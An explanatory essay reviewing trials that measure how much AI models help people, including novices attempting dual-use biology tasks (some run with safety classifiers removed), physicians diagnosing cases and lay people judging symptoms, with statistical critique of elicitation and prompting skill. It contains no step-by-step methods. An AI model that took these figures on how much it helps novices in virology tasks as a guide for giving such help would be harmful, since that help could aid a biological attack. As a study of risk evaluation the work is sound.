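# How user skill and interface design change the uplift people get from AI models

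## When people with a model do worse than the model alone

Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI model, compared with what similar people can do without one. Biosecurity researchers measure it to judge how much a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, and researchers in medicine and programming measure the same kind of difference to find out whether AI helps people do their jobs. One model can give two people very different uplift. Much depends on how well they question it and whether it refuses to answer them, and also on whether they work through a chat window or an agent that carries out tasks itself.

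An uplift trial compares people who may use an AI model (the treatment arm) with people who have only other resources, usually the internet (the control arm). Researchers often also use a script to give the model the same tasks with no participant involved, and grade its answers to get the model's standalone score. People with the model should score at least as well, since they could copy its answers. In several trials they did worse, sometimes by a lot, and in two medical trials they also did no better than people without a model.

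What such a gap means depends on its cause. If users failed to get good answers from the model, or discarded the ones they got, a more skilled user would gain more than the participants did, and the trial underestimates uplift for that user. If the scripted run had advantages that ordinary users lack, the standalone score is misleading. Both problems occur in the trials below.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of biology tasks

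*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind in biosecurity. "In silico" means that all the work happened on a computer. The team, drawn mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 57 novices, meaning people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them came from mostly non-STEM backgrounds (English, film, psychology, communications) and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between doing one task with models and the next without, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition and, typically, to a single long coding or design task.

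Participants in the treatment condition could use several large language models (LLMs) side by side, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. They could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Control participants searched the web with Google's AI summaries switched off. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. The LLMs were leading models in mid-2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

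"Novice" here refers only to knowledge of biology. Some of the 57 participants, in both cohorts, already had experience in evaluating language models and in prompt engineering.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times "more accurate" than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After statistical adjustment, controls got about 5% of answers right, which makes their odds 0.05/0.95, or roughly 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of about 18%. Allowing for rounding, this agrees with the "over 17%" reported for the treatment group, which is about 3.4 times the control group's share of right answers. Starting from the same 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 12% and 27%. The uplift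 is large, but novices with LLMs still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Novices with models beat novices without them on seven of the eight task sets. The table below lists the mean scores reported in the paper's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means the text has no figure.

| Task set | Novices with models | Novices with internet only | Experts with internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
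| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.051 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.104 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | – | 0.325 | 0.492 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | – | – | 0.605 (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | – | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.534 | 0.582 | – | average below 0.534 |
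| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding task | 0.778 | 0.167 | – | – |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Some of that advantage may come from having more time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90.

People with a model fall short of the model alone most clearly on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which both test practical laboratory knowledge. On the first, the best model working from a script scored nearly twice as high as novices with access to leading models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users were not eliciting the strongest available contributions from the LLMs. *Elicitation* covers everything a user or evaluator does to draw a capability out of a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports an eight-week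 laboratory trial, also suggests that participants may have had trouble eliciting what the models could do.

### How fair the comparison with the scripted runs is

That conclusion is plausible, but the scripted runs differed from the participants' work in ways that could open a gap even with competent users.

One difference is how the model received the question. For the multiple-choice sets, the evaluators ran the models through Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that has a built-in routine for posing and scoring such questions. The model had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Participants got the same list but had to explain the format to a chatbot, and their notes suggest that this sometimes went wrong. One wrote of a virology question that Claude may have missed that several answers could be right. Another, working on Humanity's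 Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions from many fields), complained that the model looked for the best-fitting answers when the task was to find all the correct ones.

Exact matching magnifies small slips like these. Suppose each question has five statements, the judgements on them are independent, and only a fully correct set earns credit. A score of 0.253 then corresponds to judging each statement correctly about 76% of the time, and a score of 0.492 to about 87%. A difference of roughly 11 percentage points per statement could therefore explain why the score on the molecular biology questions was about half as high. The independence assumption is crude and the real questions vary in length, but neither changes the direction of the effect. Failing to tell the model that several answers may be right is still a failure of elicitation, but it is much narrower than being unable to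 elicit the model's knowledge of biology, and adding one sentence to the prompt would fix it.

Comparing participants with the "best" model also favours the models. Evaluators identify the best model by grading all of them against the answer key, but participants without the key have to guess. In this study, even the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only about a third of all messages. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to inflate the benchmark by chance. The molecular biology set had 40 questions in the human study, and if the scripted runs covered the same 40, each model's score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Error of that size could explain part of a 24-point gap, but not all of it. The average model is a fairer benchmark for a user who does not know which one to trust, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the average is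 reported, novices matched it almost exactly (0.413 against 0.411). The paper's abstract refers to standalone LLMs in general, while Scale Labs' own summary of the study says more carefully that the *best* standalone model often outperformed novices with LLMs.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, participants scored 0.278, well above the best model's 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that back-and-forth with a model helps on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. The set had 18 questions, each attempted by one participant. A score of 0.278 matches five correct answers out of 18, and 0.211 is equivalent to just under four, so participants led by roughly one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

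Long-Form Virology, a single design task in six parts, is the only set on which models gave novices no measurable help. Control participants scored slightly higher than treatment participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups received the published paper the task is based on and had two hours to read it, and the researchers think this gave everyone the main thing a model would otherwise have supplied. The task is also nearly unusable for comparing participants with models alone. The scripted models had web access but not the paper, and two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, with each refusal scored as zero. The researchers also left a required instruction out of the participants' version, so they graded people on seven criteria in the last part and models on ten.

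The sample is also small, with the same ten participants in six of the eight task sets. Each person alternated between treatment and control, which protects that comparison from differences in ability, but the comparison with models alone still depends on how these ten people happened to use a chatbot.

The paper's inference therefore holds only in a weaker form. On two task sets, the gap is wide enough that users probably did get less from the model than they could have. How much less is unclear, and the scores alone can't show at which point the loss occurred.

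### Physicians with GPT-4, an early case

The best-known example of this pattern comes from medicine and predates the one from biosecurity. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that began at the end of November 2023 and ran into December. It used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

A trial randomly assigned 50 US physicians (26 fully qualified attendings and 24 residents still in training) to work on diagnostic cases with either GPT-4 and their usual references or the usual references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which were adapted from real patients and had never been publicly released, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers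 without knowing which group each came from.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which is not distinguishable from zero. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). That interval is wide because GPT-4 alone was run only three times through the six cases.

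Here too, the researchers and the participants prompted the model differently. Goh and colleagues developed their prompt over several iterations, following published principles of prompt design, and submitted it with the full text of each case and its questions. The physicians got a chat account and no training in prompting. Goh and colleagues suggest that the model alone may have done so much better because GPT-4's output is sensitive to the wording of a prompt. The estimated benefit was 5 points for physicians who used the chatbot more than once a month and −0.5 points for those who used it less, but the groups are tiny and both confidence intervals include zero.

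The scoring grid may also have contributed. It awarded points for each correct supporting and opposing finding, which favours long, complete answers. GPT-4 generates these quickly, while a physician trying to finish six cases in an hour has to type them. Goh and colleagues did not test whether the grid had this effect. They saved the physicians' chat transcripts and used them to confirm that the physicians had used the model, but did not report how often a correct diagnosis appeared in a chat but not on the answer sheet.

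### Where the information went missing

A later and much larger trial did make that count. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people judge symptoms. It circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The data come from August to October 2024, so these models are old as well.

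The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios about a person who falls ill at home, with the participant playing that person. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that would count as relevant. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

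People with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. Overall, about 43% of answers were right. People with chatbots did worse at naming a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% named one in each chatbot group, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of success (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The same models did far better when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenario and asked the questions directly, a test they added after preregistering the trial. They then searched all the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

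| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition appeared in the chat with a user | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

These figures split the loss into two parts. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition falls from about 95% when the model has the whole scenario to about 69% when a user describes it. This loss comes from what users tell the model or how the model handles it. The second loss is larger, with the share falling from 69% in the chat to under 34.5% in the user's final answer. Even if every user who gave a relevant condition got it from the chat, at most about half of the users whose chat contained one wrote it down.

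To examine the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for every pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. In a gallstones scenario, a user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all details that point towards gallstones. People without medical training often don't know which details matter, and a doctor taking a history would ask about them.

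The models' answers also contributed to the poor results. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice from GPT-4o to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is medically important, but the first user's message already contained enough to make self-care dangerous advice. In two other transcripts, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two more, it focused too heavily on a single side detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one of the better exchanges, a Llama 3 user noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic,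 the pain of a kidney stone, and guided it back to a correct conclusion.

Most of the model's suggestions were wrong, so users ignoring good advice does not fully explain the second loss. An average conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked only slightly better than a random draw from the model's suggestions would have. The wording of the task probably also made the loss look larger. Users had to list every condition relevant to their decision and were not penalised for wrong ones, so copying out the model's whole list would have scored around 69%. Many may simply have written down the one condition they believed in.

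Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, which was instructed to have no medical knowledge and to write short messages in lay language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people but well below the 95% from direct questioning. The shortfall suggests that routing the case through a conversation lowers accuracy whether the user is a person or a model. Comparing simulated patients with people is of little use beyond these averages, because the two groups did well on different scenarios.

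### Under-reliance as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute their novices' failure to match the models to under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a model's output when following it would have given a better result. They cite earlier research, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, as evidence that people do this even when the model outperforms them. In their own study, more deference to the models was associated with better scores.

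Their best-known supporting figure is that 83.1% of LLM-assisted novices tried to verify the models' outputs. About half (51.9%) expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. An LLM annotator extracted these figures from participants' written notes, counting someone as verifying if they mentioned a cross-check at least once. The percentages for the treatment condition all correspond to whole numbers out of 77 (64 of 77, for instance, is 83.1%), but the study had only 57 participants, so the units counted may be something like one person on one task set. The safest reading is that most participants mentioned checking at some point.

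A participant who checks a model's claim, finds it right and keeps it has relied on the model the right amount, not too little. Checking can also catch mistakes. In their notes, participants with models mentioned correcting a major error more often than controls did, by an estimated 37.2 percentage points (confidence interval 5.6 to 66.5). Zhang and colleagues think such corrections may explain the benefit of LLM access better than explanations or information-gathering do. They report no coefficient or test for the link between deference and scores, and their codebook has no entry for deference. The closest entry is for asking a model directly for the answer, which 80.5% did.

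Some arithmetic shows how much work under-reliance would have to do. Let *m* be the share of questions on which the right answer appears in the user's chat, *k* the share of those answers that the user keeps, and *r* the share of the remaining questions that the user gets right without the model's help. The user's score is then

score = *m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

Suppose participants on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test saw right answers as often as the best scripted model produced them (*m* = 0.492), and did about as well on the rest as controls did overall (*r* = 0.05). To score 0.253, they would have had to keep only 46% of the right answers they saw. The same calculation gives about 66% for LAB-Bench. Discarding more than half of all correct answers seems like a lot for people who had no biology knowledge to judge them by, most of whom had asked the model outright for the solution.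 More likely, *m* was lower than the standalone score because participants used weaker models or asked in ways that produced worse answers. Refusals probably account for little of the difference, since few participants reported trouble with safeguards.

The confidence ratings are also at least as consistent with participants accepting bad answers as with their rejecting good ones. When treatment participants said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Someone who rejects a correct answer out of caution would tend to report doubt, but these participants were often sure of wrong answers.

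Whether more deference would help depends on how good the model is at the task. Copying the best model's answers would have raised a novice's score considerably on LAB-Bench, where that model scored 0.605, but copying a model's answers on Humanity's Last Exam would have lost points. If the people checking symptoms in Bean and colleagues' study had trusted everything in the chat, they would have believed a list of conditions that was two-thirds wrong, even if the scoring happened to reward it. Those users lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which the term "under-reliance" describes poorly.

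The data needed to answer this question for biology probably exist. The platform that Zhang and colleagues used logged every query except those to Deep Research, and participants submitted their Deep Research reports separately. The published analysis of behaviour, however, draws mainly on the written notes. Searching the logs for the correct answers, as Bean and colleagues did with the conversations in their study, would give *m* and *k* directly.

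## Prompting skill and whether it predicts uplift

Users end up with worse answers than models can give, and one explanation is that many people prompt badly. Prompting skill is the ability to get useful output from a model, which means knowing what to ask, what context to give, how to follow up and how to judge the answer. If it accounts for much of the gap, skilled prompters should gain more than unskilled ones from the same model, which would make skill a moderator of uplift, meaning a characteristic that changes its size. A large laboratory trial in biosecurity looked for such differences and found none, but it had little chance of detecting any. Studies of image generation, reasoning problems and everyday chatbot use come closer to measuring skill itself and suggest that it matters, though much of that evidence is observational.

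### What prompting skill consists of

Getting help from a model takes four steps: the user describes the problem (asking), the model replies (answering), the user decides which parts of the reply to believe (judging), and the user does something with them (acting), such as writing down a diagnosis or transferring cells to a new flask. The table divides prompting skill into five parts and shows which step each part mainly affects.

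| Part of prompting skill | Example | Step it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the request | Telling the model that several options may be correct | Asking |
| Supplying context | Mentioning that a headache came on suddenly | Asking |
| Knowing the model's features | Uploading a photograph of the cells, or switching to a stronger model | Answering |
| Following up | Reporting that a step failed and asking what could have caused it | Asking again, after judging |
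| Judging answers | Noticing that a suggested reagent doesn't suit the task | Judging |

In the formula from the previous section, framing, context and features raise *m*, the share of questions on which the right answer appears in the chat. Judging raises *k*, the share of those right answers that the user keeps, and following up can raise both. No part of prompting skill directly improves acting on the answer, so someone with excellent instructions and poor sterile technique will still contaminate their cell cultures.

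Framing and knowledge of features carry over between subjects. Someone who has learned to specify an answer's format and attach the relevant document when writing marketing copy can do the same when asking about cell culture. Context carries over less well, because people new to a subject often don't know which details matter, as the patients in Bean and colleagues' scenarios showed. Following up and judging depend mostly on knowing the subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports an eight-week laboratory trial by Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues, suggests that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply, or to know what to ask next. Experts can do both, but biology benchmarks hide this difference because experts write the questions in the right technical terms.

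A novice who prompts well has some substitutes for subject knowledge. They can ask the model what information it needs, tell it to check its own answer, or put the same question to a second model. But two models may share an error, and when they disagree the novice still has to choose between them. Experiments also give feedback. For example, cells die if the instructions were bad enough. But that feedback can take days, and the novice can't tell from dead cells which instruction was wrong.

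### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading LLMs from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Participants in both arms took a four-hour introduction to LLMs before they were assigned.

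Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used low-risk materials, and the virus involved does not cause disease. Staff gave participants the goal of each task but no protocol, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant reagents. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which arm each sample came from.

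The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table takes its intervals from the paper and its rounded success rates from a separate account by Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the trial.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
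|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The primary result is very imprecise because only nine people succeeded. The confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with LLMs to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without, and in a companion survey experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%.

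After seeing how few participants had succeeded, the researchers chose to fit a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that LLMs make success on a "typical" task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that LLMs help at all. Participants with LLMs were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, all but the final step of molecular cloning, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Together, these results are best read as showing a modest average benefit.

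An average of 1.4 could mean that almost everyone gains a little, or that a few skilled users gain a lot and the rest gain nothing. The second possibility would be much more worrying for biosecurity. Hong and colleagues had some relevant data.

### How the participants used the models

Participants with LLMs sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some generated almost no tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph lets a novice show the model what the cells look like without knowing the vocabulary. The true share may be lower, because the data exported from Claude didn't include image uploads.

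In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between weeks two and eight, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping them, while controls, who had not used the models in the laboratory, became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Hong and colleagues think video may be better than text at conveying manual skills such as sterile technique. If so, the main difficulty in some tasks was carrying out the steps, which better prompting would not have fixed.

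The chat transcripts show a different problem in molecular cloning. Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents, and it often got these wrong. Participants with LLMs submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls did, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. We would expect this result if participants could prompt the models but couldn't judge their answers, but also if the models of mid-2025 couldn't do this part of the task for anyone.

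Neither prior experience with LLMs nor intensity of use predicted success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at cloning, virus production or RNA quantification. They think the lack of a link with intensity may mean that effective use requires more prompting expertise than participants had or developed. The result is equally consistent with prompting skill making no difference.

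### Why the trial could not have found a moderate effect of skill

Testing for a moderator takes far more data than testing for uplift, and some simple arithmetic shows how much more. Uplift in cell culture was 68.8% minus 55.3%, or 13.5 points. Its standard error (SE), which measures how far such an estimate would typically stray by chance, is

SE = √(0.688 × 0.312 / 77 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) ≈ 0.078,

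or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, which is why the estimate of 13.5 points isn't clearly different from zero.

If the researchers split the sample into equal halves by prompting skill and calculated uplift in each, the standard error of each uplift would be √2 times the original, or 11 points, because each half has half as many people. Subtracting one uplift from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 15.5 points, double the original. The 95% interval for the difference would therefore be about plus or minus 30 points. If skilled users had gained 20 points and unskilled users 7, the trial would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the difference. A conventional 80% chance would require around 1,700 participants. Hong and colleagues treated experience as a continuous scale instead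 of splitting the sample, which is somewhat more efficient, but the trial was still too small to detect such a difference reliably.

Predictors of success in general are easier to detect than predictors of uplift, and the same data can reveal a strong one. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). This relationship was about the same in both arms, so there is no sign from the trial that reasoning ability changed how much people gained from an LLM.

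Unexpectedly, people with more prior LLM experience seemed to gain less from LLM access in cell culture. More experienced people did somewhat better among controls, but somewhat worse among participants with LLMs. The interaction term, which measures whether the effect of LLM access differs between kinds of user, is a ratio of odds ratios here, estimated at 0.57 for each standard deviation of experience. A value below 1 means that experienced users gained less. Converting the published odds ratios into rough probabilities gives an uplift of about 1 percentage point for someone one standard deviation above the average in experience, and about 26 percentage points for someone one standard deviation below it.

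With a P value of 0.12, that pattern could easily be chance. But the confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 1.16, which is compatible with a large negative relationship but only a small positive one. The trial is some evidence against the idea that people who say they have used LLMs a lot gain *much* more from them. It is weaker evidence about prompting skill, because experience was self-reported and years of using a chatbot to edit essays may teach people little about using one for laboratory work. If self-reported experience had a correlation of 0.5 with real skill, for example, the apparent effect of skill would be half its true size, and a trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

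Intensity of use is an even poorer stand-in for prompting skill. Someone who gets a usable protocol from one good prompt generates fewer tokens than someone who keeps prompting without progress, which would lower the association between tokens and success. Diligent participants may also use the models more and succeed for other reasons, which would raise it. The odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of tokens, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For images it was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Both estimates compare participants within the LLM arm who chose to use the models to different degrees, so random assignment doesn't protect against other differences between them.

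The choice of task further weakened the test. It used cell culture, for which participants got instructions easily, so good prompting had little room to make a difference. Cloning, where they struggled to get correct answers, had too few successes to analyse.

### Adapting prompts to a better model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested what prompting contributes by randomly assigning people to different models. In December 2023, they showed each participant a target picture and asked them to reproduce it with an image generator. Participants had up to 25 minutes and at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment. Some used DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they had. The final sample was 1,893 people across all conditions. A separate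 neural network scored how closely each image resembled the target.

People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. That produced about half of the improvement (0.0084). The rest (0.0079) appeared only with prompts from people who had been working with DALL-E 3. Those prompts brought no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2, so their advantage depended on a model that could use the extra detail.

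Because people were randomly assigned to models, this is good evidence that the model caused them to write different prompts and that the difference mattered. It implies that someone who prompts a new model the way they prompted the old one may get only about half of the improvement. It also shows that ordinary users can adapt within 25 minutes by trial and error. But anyone can see whether a picture looks like the target, while a novice reading a cloning protocol can't make that comparison and so may not know that their prompt needs changing.

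Jahani and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of how skill and model quality interact. Let *θ* be the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort they put into the prompt. The quality of the output is

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*),

so more effort always helps, but by less and less. If each unit of effort costs the user *k*, the best choice of effort leads to a quality of 1 − *k*/(*θs*). Take *k* = 0.1, a weak user with skill 0.4 and a strong user with skill 0.8. With a model of capacity 0.5, they reach qualities of 0.50 and 0.75. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.75 and 0.875. The better model helps both users and halves the gap between them.

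The data partly support this. Jahani and colleagues ranked participants by how well they did in the experiment, and higher-ranked participants had a significantly smaller total gain from DALL-E 3. The published coefficients reproduce the average gain only if the ranking runs from roughly 0 to 100, although it is labeled in deciles. If it does run from 0 to 100, the gain falls from about 0.022 at the bottom to 0.011 at the top.

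The mathematical model also predicts that skilled users benefit more from adapting their prompts, but the experiment found no significant relationship between this benefit and rank (P = 0.24). This is another weak null result. The estimated benefit also falls by half from the lowest-ranked users to the highest-ranked, but the interval around that change includes zero and a modest increase. Rank is also an imperfect measure of skill, because it comes from the same task that the researchers were trying to explain.

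If the narrowing also happens with text models, trials with older models would overstate how much prompting skill matters with current ones. But a single upgrade between two image generators is weak evidence for that. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it measured the gain from a better model rather than uplift.

In a third condition, GPT-4 rewrote prompts without the users' knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. This removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (confidence interval 40% to 76%), often because GPT-4 added details that the user hadn't asked for. The rewritten prompts were better worded but lost context, because only the user knew what the picture was supposed to look like.

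### Working with AI as a separate ability

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure individual skill with AI directly by analysing 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with a model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Performance rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), reserves that word for combinations that beat both the human alone and the AI alone, and uses "augmentation" for those that beat the human alone. By these definitions, both gains are augmentation, which is the same thing as uplift. Across 106 experiments, the meta-analysis found augmentation on average but not synergy.

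Riedl and Weidmann extended item response theory, a family of statistical models psychologists use to score tests. In its simplest form, a person with ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)). This puts people and problems on one scale, so that someone given hard problems doesn't look less able. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which re-examines their results, cites clear statistical support for separating the two. Doing so improved a measure of how well the model predicts new data by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2.

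People who are good at solving problems are not necessarily the best at working with an AI, though the two abilities can overlap a good deal. Working well with an AI also takes more than prompting skill, since persistence or skill at spotting wrong answers would also help.

According to Riedl and Weidmann, this ability is best explained by theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and thinks. Users with stronger theory of mind did better when working with AI but not when working alone. Theory of mind is relevant to prompting because supplying context means guessing what information the model lacks. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with how much perspective-taking the same person showed from moment to moment. Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations based on stable traits such as education. But this part of the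 evidence is observational, because participants weren't assigned different levels of perspective-taking, so the pattern could also arise if some problems both invite a fuller explanation and suit the model better.

*Claims of emergence* goes further and states that AI access brings no benefit when theory of mind is zero. The estimate behind this claim is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a benefit. Zero is also very unlikely to represent an average user, given how much the average user gained. It is probably at or below the bottom of the scale, where the study would have had few or no participants.

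Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with lower ability gained most, although people with higher ability still had the best final scores. This may partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who solves 80% of the problems alone can gain at most 20 percentage points. The finding also fits with *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, in which the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. People with AI far outperformed people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Skill in the subject can therefore reduce uplift by leaving less to gain, but it can also improve follow-up and judgement. A study that compares experts with novices measures only the net result of both effects.

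### Experienced users of Claude

The largest dataset on experience with AI comes from Anthropic's own logs. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report, sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026, across the Claude chat service and the developer interface. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The report's headline figure of "10% higher" expresses the same kind of difference in relative terms.

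Longer-standing users might have brought easier tasks. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow category of request, the difference shrank to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, the type of use and the country raised it to about 4. Longer-standing users were also more likely to refine their work over several turns and less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction, which is consistent with their being better at following up.

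Anthropic acknowledges that learning may not be the cause. People who signed up early may always have been more technical, and those who found Claude unhelpful have probably left. The data compare different people at different stages rather than following the same people as they gain experience. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, but transcripts don't show whether the code kept running or the advice was sound. Users who phrase their goals clearly, or who say thank you at the end, may look more successful than they were.

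In an earlier report in the series, published in January 2026, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. This may be because people who write at a higher level ask about harder things, or because Claude gives a shallower answer when the same question is asked in plainer language. The second explanation would put novices at a disadvantage, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

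Following the same users over time would help distinguish learning from the departure of dissatisfied users. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI. But even a clean measure of learning would not measure uplift, because Anthropic's logs don't record what users could have done without Claude. A success rate that is 4 points higher therefore doesn't imply that uplift is 4 points higher. Someone who knows a subject well may have more successful conversations about it but need them less.

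## What training participants changes

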